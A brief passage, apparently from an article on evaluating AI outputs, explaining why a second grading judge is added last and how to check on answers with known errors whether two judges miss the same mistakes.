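Adding a second judge comes last because a single reasoning judge can take thousands of GPU-hours per run, as it did for Liu, Yu and colleagues. Before adding it, a team can have both judges grade a few hundred answers with known errors. If both miss the same errors, the second judge won't help much.
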